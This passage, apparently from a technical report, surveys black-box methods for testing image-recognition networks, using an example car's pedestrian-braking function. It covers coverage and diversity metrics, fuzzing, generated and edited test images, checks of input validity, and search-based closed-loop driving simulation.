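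Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied measures that need neither the tested network nor its training data. Their best performer, geometric diversity, takes three steps. A separate, publicly available network called VGG-16, trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a row of numbers called features. The tester rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 and stacks the rows into a matrix V, with one row per image. The score is the determinant of V multiplied by its transpose:

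G = det(V × Vᵀ)

This determinant equals the squared volume of the box whose edges are the rows. For two images with two features each, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a square of area 1, so the score is 1. Two nearly identical images, with rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), form a thin parallelogram of area 0.1, so the score is 0.01. For realistic sets the determinant can be too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm.

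The volume interpretation explains the limit on set size. Three rows with two features each lie in one plane, and a box in a plane has no volume. In general, a set of n images described by m features scores zero whenever n is greater than m, however varied the images are. The VGG-16 layer they normally use has 512 features, and for larger sets they use a layer with more. Two images with identical features also reduce the score to zero, so a tester must delete duplicates first. Successive frames of one approach to a pedestrian are nearly duplicates, so it is sensible to use one frame per demand.

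Geometric diversity lacks two of the properties that Kim and colleagues require. Adding an image multiplies the score by the squared distance of its row from the space that the other rows span, so the score falls if that distance is less than 1. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) score 1, and adding (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) lowers it to 0.25. The metric also has no useful maximum that could count as full coverage. A tester can use it to tell which of two sets of 300 images is more varied, but not whether 300 images are enough.

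To check that geometric diversity follows real variety, Aghababaeyan and colleagues started with sets of 100 images of a single kind, such as deer, and gradually replaced some of them with other kinds, such as trucks, until all ten kinds were present. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation of the features rose less steadily, and it can mislead because two tight clusters far apart can have a larger standard deviation than a set in which every image is different. A measure based on how well the images compress together hardly changed and took about an hour to compute for each set.

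### Coverage of outputs

A tester can also measure how much of the network's range of outputs (its co-domain) the tests have produced. Guo and colleagues describe several such criteria. The simplest checks how evenly the tests are distributed over the classes. Another counts inputs near a decision boundary, identified by the network's low confidence, and a stricter version counts them separately for each pair of classes. For networks that can report several objects at once, the criterion counts combinations of labels, such as the 45 possible pairs among ten kinds of object.

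These criteria need the network's outputs, and those based on boundaries also need its confidence scores, which a supplier's interface may not provide. Full coverage means that the tests have made the network output every class, or every combination of labels.

For the braking function, a tester could divide the outputs by the box's position in the image, its height and its confidence score. This could show, for instance, that no test had produced a box at the far left edge. But the output "no pedestrian" covers both an empty road and every person the network missed, so a test set with a thousand misses could have the same output coverage as one with none. Output coverage works better for ghost braking, because the failure is itself a reported box.

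| Measure | What the tester needs | What the best score means |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of attributes | A list of attributes and a label for each test | Every listed pair, triple or full combination occurred at least once |
| Learned features | An autoencoder trained on representative images | Every feasible combination of learned features occurred at least once |
| Geometric diversity | A public network that extracts features | No maximum; a higher score means a more varied set of the same size |
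| Outputs | The network's answers, sometimes with confidence scores | Every class or combination of answers occurred at least once |

Guo and colleagues also describe a criterion for driving scenarios called test suite instance space adequacy. It needs results from earlier tests to select the scenario features that most affect safety. It then projects all the scenarios onto a two-dimensional map. Coverage is the area that the tests span divided by the area that all scenarios span. The method also measures the region where tests fail.

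### Neuron coverage as the white-box comparison

Only 12.7% of the coverage criteria in the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed are black-box criteria, which need no access to the network's internals. Most of the criteria derive from the neuron coverage of Pei and colleagues, which is the percentage of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test.

Full neuron coverage proved easy to reach. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), a test set can activate every neuron while the network remains vulnerable to trivial changes in its input. Researchers responded with finer criteria. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted a strict criterion from conventional software testing, which requires tests to show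 that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Surprise coverage compares the neurons' response to each test image with their responses to the training images, and the test images should range from familiar to novel.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) points out that images that could never occur in use can raise a network's neuron coverage. A conventional program's validation code rejects invalid input, so a test with such input covers only that code, but a network has no separate part for rejecting it. The test set with higher coverage therefore isn't necessarily the better one, and finer coverage criteria don't remove this problem.

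### Whether the scores predict faults

A tester wants a higher score to mean that the set finds more of the network's faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of black-box and white-box measures on this point. They tested six pairings of four public datasets of small images (handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers, and everyday objects and animals) with five network designs. For each pairing, they drew 60 random subsets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of faults the subset revealed. A rank correlation is 1 if the higher-scoring subset always reveals more faults, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

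They counted faults by grouping similar misclassified images. To test whether the groups were meaningful, they retrained two of the networks on 85% of the images in one group, then tested them on the rest of that group and on the other groups. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% to 69% of the held-out images in the same group, but only 28% to 30% of the images in other groups. This supports treating a group as roughly one fault, though the improvement on other groups suggests that the groups overlap.

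Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with faults, of roughly 0.25 to 0.39, in all 30 combinations of pairing and size. The simpler spread measure was significantly and positively correlated with them in 10 of the 30. The seven white-box criteria together produced 18 significant positive correlations out of 210, two of them from neuron coverage. Chance alone would produce about five at that significance level, so the white-box criteria's link to faults is weak but not absent.

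A correlation near 0.3 is weak. By a standard approximation, the more diverse of two randomly chosen subsets of the same size will reveal more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The results are also more uniform than expected. With 60 subsets, an estimated correlation should typically differ from the true value by about 0.13. If the true value were 0.31 in every case, about a third of the 30 results should not have been statistically significant, but all of them were. It would be worth replicating the results independently before relying on the exact figures.

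The study's design may also favour geometric diversity, because VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the fault groups. Images that are far apart by VGG-16's features tend to fall into different groups. Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for this effect by grouping all the test images, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and checking whether subsets covering more groups also revealed more faults. They found no significant positive link in eight comparisons. This is reassuring, but it doesn't replace counting faults without VGG-16, for example by having people sort the failures by apparent cause.

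The networks in the study were also far less accurate than a safety function has to be. They misclassified 12% to 17% of their test images, so even a subset of 100 contained a dozen or more errors to sort into faults. A braking function that meets its target of one miss in 1,000 demands would produce about one failure in a set of 1,000, which leaves almost nothing to correlate with diversity. It is unknown whether the link between diversity and faults holds when failures are this rare. None of the datasets involved road scenes or finding objects in a larger image.

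In a preliminary experiment, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that neither diversity nor coverage was related to the share of images that the network got wrong. More diverse subsets contained more kinds of errors, but not more errors overall. Developers need that variety when they are looking for faults to fix.

Other studies of white-box criteria reached similar or worse results. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even coincide with finding fewer faults. Guo and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on why earlier experiments looked better. Those experiments used adversarial inputs, which are images with tiny changes computed to fool the network, and errors appeared mostly because of these changes. On natural images, Li and colleagues found no significant link between neuron-based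 coverage and the error rate. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that later studies found little or no correlation between neuron coverage and the adequacy of a test set.

The evidence on input distribution coverage is more favourable. Kim and colleagues describe its correlation with fault detection as strong, but their own experiments show that a coverage score depends heavily on how the measure divides the inputs. They applied a published clustering method to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, and obtained 40 clusters. Forty images, one from each cluster, gave full coverage by that measure, though they are far too few to replace the full test set.

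They also question whether coverage should predict faults at all. A set made up only of extreme cases may find many faults but cover few conditions. For example, the 1,000 simulated dusk cases from the first section revealed 200 misses but cover at most 54 of the 1,296 possible combinations in the attribute list, about 4%.

Tests that find no failure today may also become useful later. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared how many of them two test sets could tell apart from the original. The ordinary test images detected 44. Copies of these images, altered to lie closer to the network's decision boundaries without changing any of its answers, detected 46. The difference is tiny, but it contradicts the assumption that altered images must make a weaker test set if they cause no errors. A supplier that retrains its network every few months has good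 reason to keep such borderline images.

### Using coverage to find gaps

Defenders of coverage can accept most of this and point out that code coverage has the same weakness. As *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* notes, researchers have long disputed the link between code coverage and fault finding, and industry uses it anyway because it is cheap and straightforward. Code coverage is useful mainly because it shows which code the tests never reached. A coverage criterion for the conditions of use likewise shows which conditions the tests missed, whether or not its percentage predicts anything.

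Random sampling can leave such gaps, as with the dusk scenario. In the example car's profile, one demand in 1,000 involves a pedestrian stepping out from behind an object in fog (2% × 5%, if the two are independent), so a tester who draws 1,000 demands at random has a 37% chance of drawing none. The missing pair is easy to spot in a coverage report and easy to add in a simulator.

Counting the examples of each combination of conditions is more informative than recording only whether one exists. The images that Herd and colleagues used showed only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, but a criterion that requires one example would treat that combination as covered. A tester who had set a minimum of, say, 100 examples for each pair of conditions would have noticed the shortage before running the detector.

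Testers can also use coverage to compare a test set with real use. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* recommends that an adequacy metric assess how well the test data match the operating environment. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* describes a suitable variant, set difference coverage, which is the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If the logs of cars on the road contain 168 of the example's pairs and 21 of those never occur in the tests, the figure is 12.5%, and the tester knows which 21 pairs to add. Someone must first label the logs for light, weather, clothing and so on.

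This defence works best for attributes that people have named. Gaps in learned features are harder to act on, and geometric diversity doesn't identify gaps. It is better suited to choosing which images to label when a tester has 100,000 unlabelled ones and can label only 500. Kao and colleagues mention this kind of selection as a common use of such metrics, and a 60% chance of picking the better of two sets is useful if the metric takes only a few seconds to compute. They also report that practitioners in recent interviews found the existing metrics and tools difficult to use, partly because each has its own set-up and some have no public code.

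A coverage report can't show a gap in an attribute that nobody listed, such as reflective strips. Metrics that use another network's features have some advantage, because a network such as VGG-16 may respond to the strips anyway. But it also responds to hedges, shop fronts and the colour of the sky, so a thousand pictures of one pedestrian in front of a thousand different buildings would earn a high diversity score. A diversity metric can also only rank images that the tester already has, so someone must first have photographed a person in a reflective vest, whether deliberately or by chance.

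## Generating single test inputs

If a test set has no images of pedestrians stepping out in fog or wearing reflective vests, the tester can photograph such scenes, stage them in a simulator, or make the images from existing ones. The last option is usually the cheapest, and a program can make thousands of images this way. Every black-box method for this submits images to the network and works from its outputs. The methods differ in what they change, how they decide what to try next, and how often they produce images that provide no useful evidence.

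### Changing real images

The simplest method is to alter labelled photographs, much as in metamorphic testing. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an open-source library with 38 such changes, including blur, sensor noise, fog, snow and shifts in brightness. The library can also blend a recorded video of rain into successive frames, so that the streaks move naturally instead of flickering, or simulate drops that land on the lens and slide down. This helps test the braking function, which depends on several images in a row.

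Most of the changes come in five strengths. To set the maximum, three assessors independently raised the strength until a person could no longer tell from the image how to drive, and Leonhard and colleagues put the limit just below that point. The tool runs all five strengths on stored images, but in simulated drives it starts at the weakest and stops at the first failure. In both cases, the tester needs to know only whether the network was right, and can rerun the same images on every retrained version. The library also has variants that damage the pixels the network relies on most, but these are white-box methods.

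Testing one change at a time misses failures that occur only when two changes are combined, such as rain and dusk. With 38 changes at five strengths each, every photograph has 703 × 25 = 17,575 pairs of different changes. A search can look for the harmful pairs without running all of them.

### A search, step by step

The basic search has six steps:

1. Choose a seed, an image that the network gets right.
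2. Change it slightly, in a way that should not alter the right answer.
3. Query the network with the changed image.
4. Score the result.
5. Keep the image as the next seed if the score improved and the image is still valid. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat until a target is met or the budget runs out.

Suppose the example car's network reports a confidence between 0 and 1 with each box, and the car ignores boxes below 0.50. The search can then use the confidence minus 0.50 as its score and try to lower it, with a negative score counting as a miss. The seed is a photograph of a pedestrian in a dark coat 25 metres away, whom the network detects with a confidence of 0.91. These figures are illustrative.

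| Query | Change | Confidence | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Darken the seed by 20% | 0.78 | 0.28 | Keep |
| 2 | Shift image 1 left by five pixels | 0.80 | 0.30 | Discard, no improvement |
| 3 | Add light rain to image 1 | 0.63 | 0.13 | Keep |
| 4 | Blur image 3 slightly | 0.57 | 0.07 | Keep |
| 5 | Add heavy rain to image 4 | 0.12 | −0.38 | Discard, a person can't find the pedestrian either |
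| 6 | Darken image 4 by a further 10% | 0.46 | −0.04 | Record as a failure, the pedestrian is plainly visible |

The tester can now undo the changes one at a time. If image 6 without the blur still scores below zero, the blur was irrelevant and the developers should look at rain combined with low light. After a shift like the five-pixel one in query 2, the tester has to move the true box by the same amount, or the network's box will appear to be in the wrong place.

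Some interfaces return boxes without confidences. A score based only on "detected" or "missed" stays constant until the box disappears, so it gives the search no guidance before then. The overlap between the reported box and the true one is a possible substitute, because the box may drift or shrink before it disappears.

A search that follows a single image can also get stuck when every small change makes the score worse. Most tools therefore work from many seed images at once, and much of the difference between them is in how they decide which images to keep.

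### Fuzzing guided by outputs

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) presents a fuzzer called CoDoFuzz, which keeps an image if the network has seldom given that kind of answer before. The tool sorts answers into a grid with a row for each class and a column for each range of confidence. If the network classifies a picture of a ship as "truck" with a confidence of 0.689, the answer goes in the truck row, in the column for 0.6 to 0.7. Unless that cell is already full, the tool adds the image to the test set and to the seeds it alters.

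The rule works because the network's errors are spread over the grid differently from its correct answers. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, most correct answers had high confidence, while the errors ranged widely and mostly had low confidence. A tool that tries to fill every cell therefore collects many errors.

Gupta and colleagues started from 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and altered them by cropping, rotating, blurring and similar changes, for at most 10,000 rounds or six hours. They then repeated the process with the same seeds and changes, using each of ten white-box coverage criteria to choose which images to keep. The table compares CoDoFuzz with the best of the ten on each measure, averaged over five runs.

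| Dataset | Failures: CoDoFuzz | Failures: best white-box | Distinct errors: CoDoFuzz | Distinct errors: best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,487 | 842 | 57 | 50 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 2,384 | 2,227 | 55 | 51 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2,425 | 1,992 | 72 | 66 |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 2,496 | 1,756 | 83 | 84 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 3,704 | 2,762 | 1,059 | 891 |
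| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 5,206 | 3,143 | 1,660 | 1,119 |

A "distinct error" here is a pair of correct class and wrong answer, such as a ship classified as a truck. Ten classes allow 90 such pairs. A network that answers only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" has two, so for the braking function the number of distinct errors would be almost useless as a measure of how many faults the tests revealed.

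The failure counts also partly reflect how readily each rule accepts images. Plain neuron coverage collected one failure on the digits, where the network has only 236 neurons and the rule soon has nothing new to cover. Gupta and colleagues did not compare CoDoFuzz with other black-box methods, or with keeping every altered image. Retraining the digit network on CoDoFuzz's images raised its accuracy on randomly altered images from 92.2% to 98.5%, but images from one of the white-box criteria raised it almost as much, to 98.3%.

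### Sampling from a generative model

Fuzzing produces inputs that closely resemble its seeds. If no seed shows a pedestrian from behind, cropping and blurring won't produce one. A generative model learns to produce new images like those in its training set, so it can create images that differ more from the seeds. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) presents CIT4DNN, which generates images to reach full input distribution coverage. This coverage is computed on the short list of numbers an autoencoder uses to represent each image.

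The method divides the range of each number into, say, 20 equally likely intervals and computes a set of rows that covers every feasible combination of intervals for any three numbers. It then picks a value from each interval in a row, and the autoencoder's second network turns the row into an image. The method generates all the images before the first query. The tester can also set how unusual the images should be, because a row's distance from the centre of the number space indicates how likely the row is.

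These images have no seeds and therefore no labels, so Dola used differential testing with two networks trained for the same task, and counted every image on which they disagreed as a "fault". For runway images, where the networks estimate an aircraft's heading, they disagreed if their answers had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range.

| Images | Disagreements among common inputs | Disagreements among rare inputs |
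|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 768 of 14,658 (5%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (20%) |
| Runways | 1,739 of 13,504 (13%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17%) |
| Simulated roads | 1,567 of 26,028 (6%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6%) |

The common inputs come from the central 99% of the autoencoder's distribution, and the rare ones from a thin band that makes up about one part in 10,000 of it. Random sampling almost never reaches that band. For the digits, 1.5 billion random samples drawn in an hour covered only 88% of the combinations, while CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,000 images in 74 seconds.

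Dola also compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, an earlier tool that searches the same kind of latent space. On common digits, SINVAD found 842 disagreements in five hours, and a single pass of CIT4DNN found 671. With two images per row, CIT4DNN found 1,339, using tests it generated in 50 seconds.

The results for rare inputs need some caution, because Dola checked the realism of images only from the common region, but the increase in disagreements comes from the rare one. Two networks can easily disagree about a squiggle that is not a digit. The images were also small, at most 160 by 320 pixels, and an autoencoder may blur away details such as a distant pedestrian.

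### Editing named features

Developers cannot tell what to fix from a low-confidence image or a row of abstract numbers. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) instead edits named features. The tester writes a requirement, such as "if a pedestrian is in the path in front of the rover, label it as a pedestrian", and lists features that should make no difference, such as the background. A diffusion model, which creates or edits images from written instructions, then changes one feature and leaves the rest of the scene alone.

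When edited images cause failures, a second model that can answer questions about images compares each one with its original and describes what changed. A program groups similar descriptions, and the next round of edits targets the features that occur most often. In one case the tester had listed black, green and blue as vehicle colours, and the analysis added teal.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network on simulated road images, a detector on a NASA rover and a network that finds big rocks in pictures of Mars. For each requirement, they started with 100 images that the network handled correctly and made ten edited versions of each image for every feature. On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. One requirement was that the car not accelerate when a vehicle is within ten metres ahead in its lane. Changing that vehicle's colour to green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, changing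 it to blue in 11.3%, and changing the vehicle to a truck in 10.5%. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than green vehicles overall, so the effects of two features don't simply add up.

"Accelerates behind green cars" is much closer to a fault in the sense used here than a set of misclassified images is, and developers can collect training images to match it. The study did not compare its method with another. The unedited images all passed, so the editing must have caused the failures, though the editor might have changed more than the named feature. Reassuringly, some edits caused no failures, such as background changes under four of the driving requirements.

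Someone testing the braking function could use this method to put a reflective vest on every pedestrian in the test set. They would still need to check the edited images against photographs, because an editing model may draw the reflective strips without reproducing their glare under headlights.

### Searching along the boundary

Counting failures can be misleading about a network's quality, since any network fails if the input is strange enough. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, examine how strange it must be. Their tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs where the network gets one right and the other wrong. For handwritten digits, it slightly moves the control points of the digit's curves and redraws it, rather than altering pixels directly.

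Let m(x) be the network's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so that m is negative when the answer is wrong. For a pair a and b, the search minimises the product

m(a) × m(b)

which is negative only when the pair straddles the boundary. A second score rewards pairs whose members are close together and which lie far from the pairs already found. In the braking example, images 4 and 6 scored 0.07 and −0.04, and the only difference between them is 10% in brightness. They would qualify as such a pair.

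Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on two digit classifiers, with accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%, and showed people 90 of the misclassified images from each. People still recognised the original digit in 82 of the weaker network's images and 69 of the stronger one's, though with much less confidence for the stronger network's. The difference was larger for two versions of a simulated lane-keeping car, where a road counted as valid if it met American road-design guidelines. Of the 142 roads on which the well-trained version left its lane, 1 was valid, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorly trained version. A tester can use this to compare a supplier's new version with the old one, because the network has improved if its failures move from ordinary scenes towards scenes that people also find hard.

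*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) spreads the search over a map instead. The axes are two features people can understand, such as the boldness and slant of a digit, and each cell holds the image closest to failure found so far with that combination. The tool picks a filled cell at random, changes its image, measures the new image's features, and puts it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds an image further from failure. For the example car, the axes could be scene brightness and the pedestrian's height in pixels, and the finished map would show the combinations at which misses begin.

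In one-hour runs on a digit classifier with 99.8% accuracy, DeepHyperion found on average between 1,163 and 7,292 failing images, depending on the pair of features. DeepJanus found 43, and DLFuzz, a white-box tool that adds noise to pixels, found 111. Zohdinasab and colleagues also counted distinct failures, defined as map cells with at least one failing image. DeepHyperion filled more than 100 such cells for every pair of features, significantly more than either of the other tools. This measure favours DeepHyperion because it is designed to fill cells, while DeepJanus is designed to keep only a few pairs of images that lie far apart.

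The features have to be measurable. Zohdinasab and colleagues also wanted to use the smoothness of the digits, but their assessors often disagreed about it and no formula matched their ratings, so they dropped it.

### Inputs that prove nothing

All the failure counts so far rely on the assumption that each generated image has a correct label and that the tester knows it. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examines this assumption for five generators, including DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD and DeepJanus. It defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Each tool altered images of a handwritten 5 and of a 5 on a house number until the network misclassified them, and all but DeepJanus did the same with images of a pizza. Then 220 people on a crowdsourcing site said what they saw in the images,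 with two people viewing each one.

Most of the images were valid, but many no longer matched their assumed label. Among the valid house numbers, only 38% on average still looked like a 5. SINVAD and DeepJanus did worst, at 9% each. Of SINVAD's 100 reported failures on house numbers, both assessors judged 67 to be valid, so only about six were real errors by the network. In most of the others, SINVAD had turned the 5 into another digit, which the network may well have classified correctly. DLFuzz kept the label in 99% of handwritten digits, because it changes the pixels only slightly, but in only 50% of house numbers.

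Automatic checks catch some invalid inputs. Riccio and Tonella tried two, both based on an autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. The autoencoder reproduces images poorly when they differ from its training data, so the checks reject an image if its reproduction error is above a threshold. They accepted 84% of the generated inputs and matched human judgments 78% of the time.

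The checks rejected some valid inputs and accepted some invalid ones. They rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's digits, mostly because the background was no longer pure black, although people could read most of them. They accepted all of SINVAD's pizza images, including some that people saw as a meaningless jumble, because the jumble was made of ordinary textures. Neither check tests whether the label has changed.

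*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents a more accurate check of test inputs that involves people where needed. It describes a company that adds snow to photographs of power lines taken in South Korea, to test its fault detector for Canadian winters. Some of the images were white-outs in which no expert could have seen a fault, and others had snowflakes scattered nonsensically over the picture.

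HiL-TV compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, such as how much of the edges and textures survives. A simple classifier, trained on pairs that people have judged, predicts whether the new pair is valid. If the classifier's confidence is low, a person decides, and the tool retrains the classifier on the answer. HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two single-measure checks, for the same amount of manual work. Because it needs an original for comparison, it can check copies of a photograph with rain added, but not images that CIT4DNN generates without an original.

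Even with a check this accurate, many reported failures can be false, because networks fail far more often on invalid images. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 images of pedestrians, 1,000 of them invalid, and the check classifies 97% of each kind correctly. It passes 8,730 valid images and 30 invalid ones. If the network misses the pedestrian in 1% of the valid images and 80% of the invalid ones, the tester gets 87 real failures and 24 false ones, so more than a fifth of the reported failures are false. A person can look through those 111 images in an hour, so it makes sense to have a program filter all the images and people review only the failures, checking whether the pedestrian is visible, whether the true box is still in the right place, and whether the scene could occur on a road where the car is meant to work.

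### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the supplier's interface returns, how many queries the tester can afford, and what the images are for.

| Method | What the tester needs | Images per run in the published experiments | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed changes (PerturbationDrive) | Labelled photographs; right or wrong answers | Five strengths per change and photograph | Finding how much rain or darkness the network tolerates; retesting new versions |
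| Output-guided fuzzing (CoDoFuzz) | Labelled photographs; class and confidence | Up to 10,000 | Collecting many failures for retraining |
| Generative sampling (CIT4DNN) | An autoencoder trained on suitable images; a second network or people to judge the answers | About 13,500 to 30,000 | Rare combinations that no photograph shows |
| Feature editing (SeFaR) | Images that meet a written requirement; an image-editing model | 1,000 per feature | Naming the cause of failures |
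| Boundary search (DeepJanus) | A way to redraw the input from a few parameters; confidence | Up to about 400,000 for digits | Comparing two versions of a network |
| Feature map (DeepHyperion) | The same, plus measurable features | As many as fit in an hour for digits | Seeing which conditions produce failures |

Query time alone can rule out a method. A bought-in camera unit that processes ten images a second would need about 17 minutes for 10,000 images and 11 hours for 400,000. If each query is a simulated drive lasting several minutes, even 10,000 queries are impractical on one computer. When Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a lane-keeping car in simulation, they allowed ten hours instead of one and found between 140 and 213 failures per run instead of thousands.

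For the braking function, testers can sensibly start with fixed changes to real photographs, which need the least from the supplier and rarely alter the label if the strengths are modest. If these tests show that rain at dusk is a problem, the step-by-step search can find the mildest combination that causes a miss. Feature editing suits gaps found in a coverage report and suspicions such as the one about the reflective vest. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion are harder to apply here, because a street scene has no equivalent of a digit's control points unless the tester builds the scene in a simulator.

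## Searching for failures in closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop, or online, test, a simulator supplies images to the network and moves the car in response to its outputs, so each decision changes the next image. An offline test uses stored images. Errors that look harmless on single images can add up once the car is moving.

### Small errors that add up

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares offline and online testing on three public networks that steer a car from camera images. The 90 test scenarios, generated in a commercial driving simulator, covered every pair of values of 32 attributes such as road shape and weather. In the offline test, each network received images from a simulated car that followed the road correctly, and passed if its steering angle was wrong by less than 2.5° on average. In the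 online test, the network steered the car itself, and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The two limits correspond because a car heading 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, a cautious allowance for a driver's reaction time.

| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online |
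|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The offline and online tests disagreed on 46% to 63% of the scenarios. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline and failed online. In the other two, the road ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail the online test.

In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. A persistent error of 1° is enough, since at 30 km/h a car heading 1° off course moves 15 cm sideways every second, or 1.5 metres in about ten seconds. An offline test can't reveal this drift because every stored image shows the road from a correctly positioned car, regardless of how the network steered on the previous image.

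Offline failures were still informative, since 74 of the 76 were also failures online, but offline passes were much less so, because 150 of the 194 became failures online. The networks failed 224 of the 270 online tests, so a better network might show fewer disagreements between offline and online results. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which an offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting whether the two results would agree was right 71% of the time.

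Delays in the braking function add up much as lane drift does. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres for each extra image the function needs before it brakes.

### What a search needs

A single closed-loop run in that study took up to 30 minutes, so a tester can run only a tiny fraction of the possible scenarios. Search-based testing concentrates the runs where earlier results suggest a failure is near. The tester supplies scenario parameters with allowed ranges, a simulator, an oracle that decides whether a run failed, and a fitness function that measures how close the run came to failing.

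*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes an open-source platform built on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A scenario sets the weather, the length of each traffic light phase, and each pedestrian's body model, walking path and start time. For collisions, the natural fitness function is the smallest distance between the car and anyone it could hit. Like the confidence score in a search over single images, this distance guides the search before the first failure, because a run with a gap of 2 metres is more promising than one with a gap of 20 metres.

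Parameter values also need an order, because a search works by making small steps. To search over road shapes and image changes such as fog and blur, Leonhard and colleagues first ranked the image changes by how much each degraded a lane-keeping network, using 2,450 simulated drives. Their default search allows up to 7,500 drives of 30 seconds, which would take about 62 hours if run one after another at real-time speed. Running several simulators in parallel helps, and Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios completed grew almost in proportion to the number of simulators.

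### One generation, worked through

Suppose the example car approaches at 50 km/h, and the simulation starts when it is 80 metres from the point where a pedestrian will cross. The pedestrian stands 3 metres to the side of the car's path. The search varies the pedestrian's walking speed and start time. Its objectives are to minimise the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, and to keep the walking speed close to an ordinary 1.4 m/s, because failures with pedestrians walking at ordinary speeds will happen more often in use. All figures are illustrative.

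The search starts with three random scenarios (A to C), then makes three new ones by combining or slightly changing them (D to F).

| Scenario | Origin | Walking speed | Start time | Car's distance when the pedestrian enters its path | Smallest distance | Difference from 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 1.4 m/s | 1.0 s | 36 m | 20 m | 0 |
| B | Random | 1.8 m/s | 2.5 s | 22 m | 6 m | 0.4 |
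| C | Random | 0.9 m/s | 0.5 s | 27 m | 5 m | 0.5 |
| D | Speed from C, start time from A | 0.9 m/s | 1.0 s | 20 m | 0 m, hit at 20 km/h | 0.5 |
| E | A with a later start | 1.4 m/s | 1.8 s | 25 m | 9 m | 0 |
| F | B with a later start | 1.8 m/s | 2.8 s | 18 m | 2 m | 0.4 |

In scenario D, the pedestrian needs 3.3 seconds to reach the car's path and enters it 4.3 seconds into the run, when the car has covered 60 of its 80 metres. The car needs 12 metres to brake to a stop from 50 km/h. The function reacts to most pedestrians in 0.3 seconds, which would leave enough room, but it takes 0.7 seconds to react to slow ones like this one, a weakness the tester doesn't know about. The car travels 10 metres in that time, leaving only 10 metres for braking.

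The algorithm now decides which scenarios to keep. In NSGA-II, a common choice for searches with several objectives, one scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. D dominates C, E dominates A, and F dominates B, so D, E and F become the parents of the next generation. Scenario E is far from a collision, but it keeps ordinary walkers in the search. Ranking the six by smallest distance alone would have kept D, F and C.

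### Spending fewer costly runs

Real searches may have more than two objectives, and they keep perhaps 10 to 75 scenarios per generation, each of which may take minutes to run. In *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) tested Pylot, an open-source driving system built from several networks, against six requirements, including avoiding pedestrians, staying in the lane and obeying traffic lights. Many-objective algorithms treat each requirement as a separate target and drop it once a test has violated it. In CARLA, one run took 5 to 10 minutes, so 1,000 runs would take three and a half to seven days.

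Their method, SAMOTA, replaces most of those runs with surrogate models, cheap statistical models that predict a scenario's fitness from its parameters. It alternates between two steps:

1. Three kinds of model, trained on all results so far, predict the fitness of many candidate scenarios. For each requirement that no test has yet violated, the simulator runs the most dangerous candidate and the one on which the models disagree most. With six requirements open, this costs at most 12 runs.
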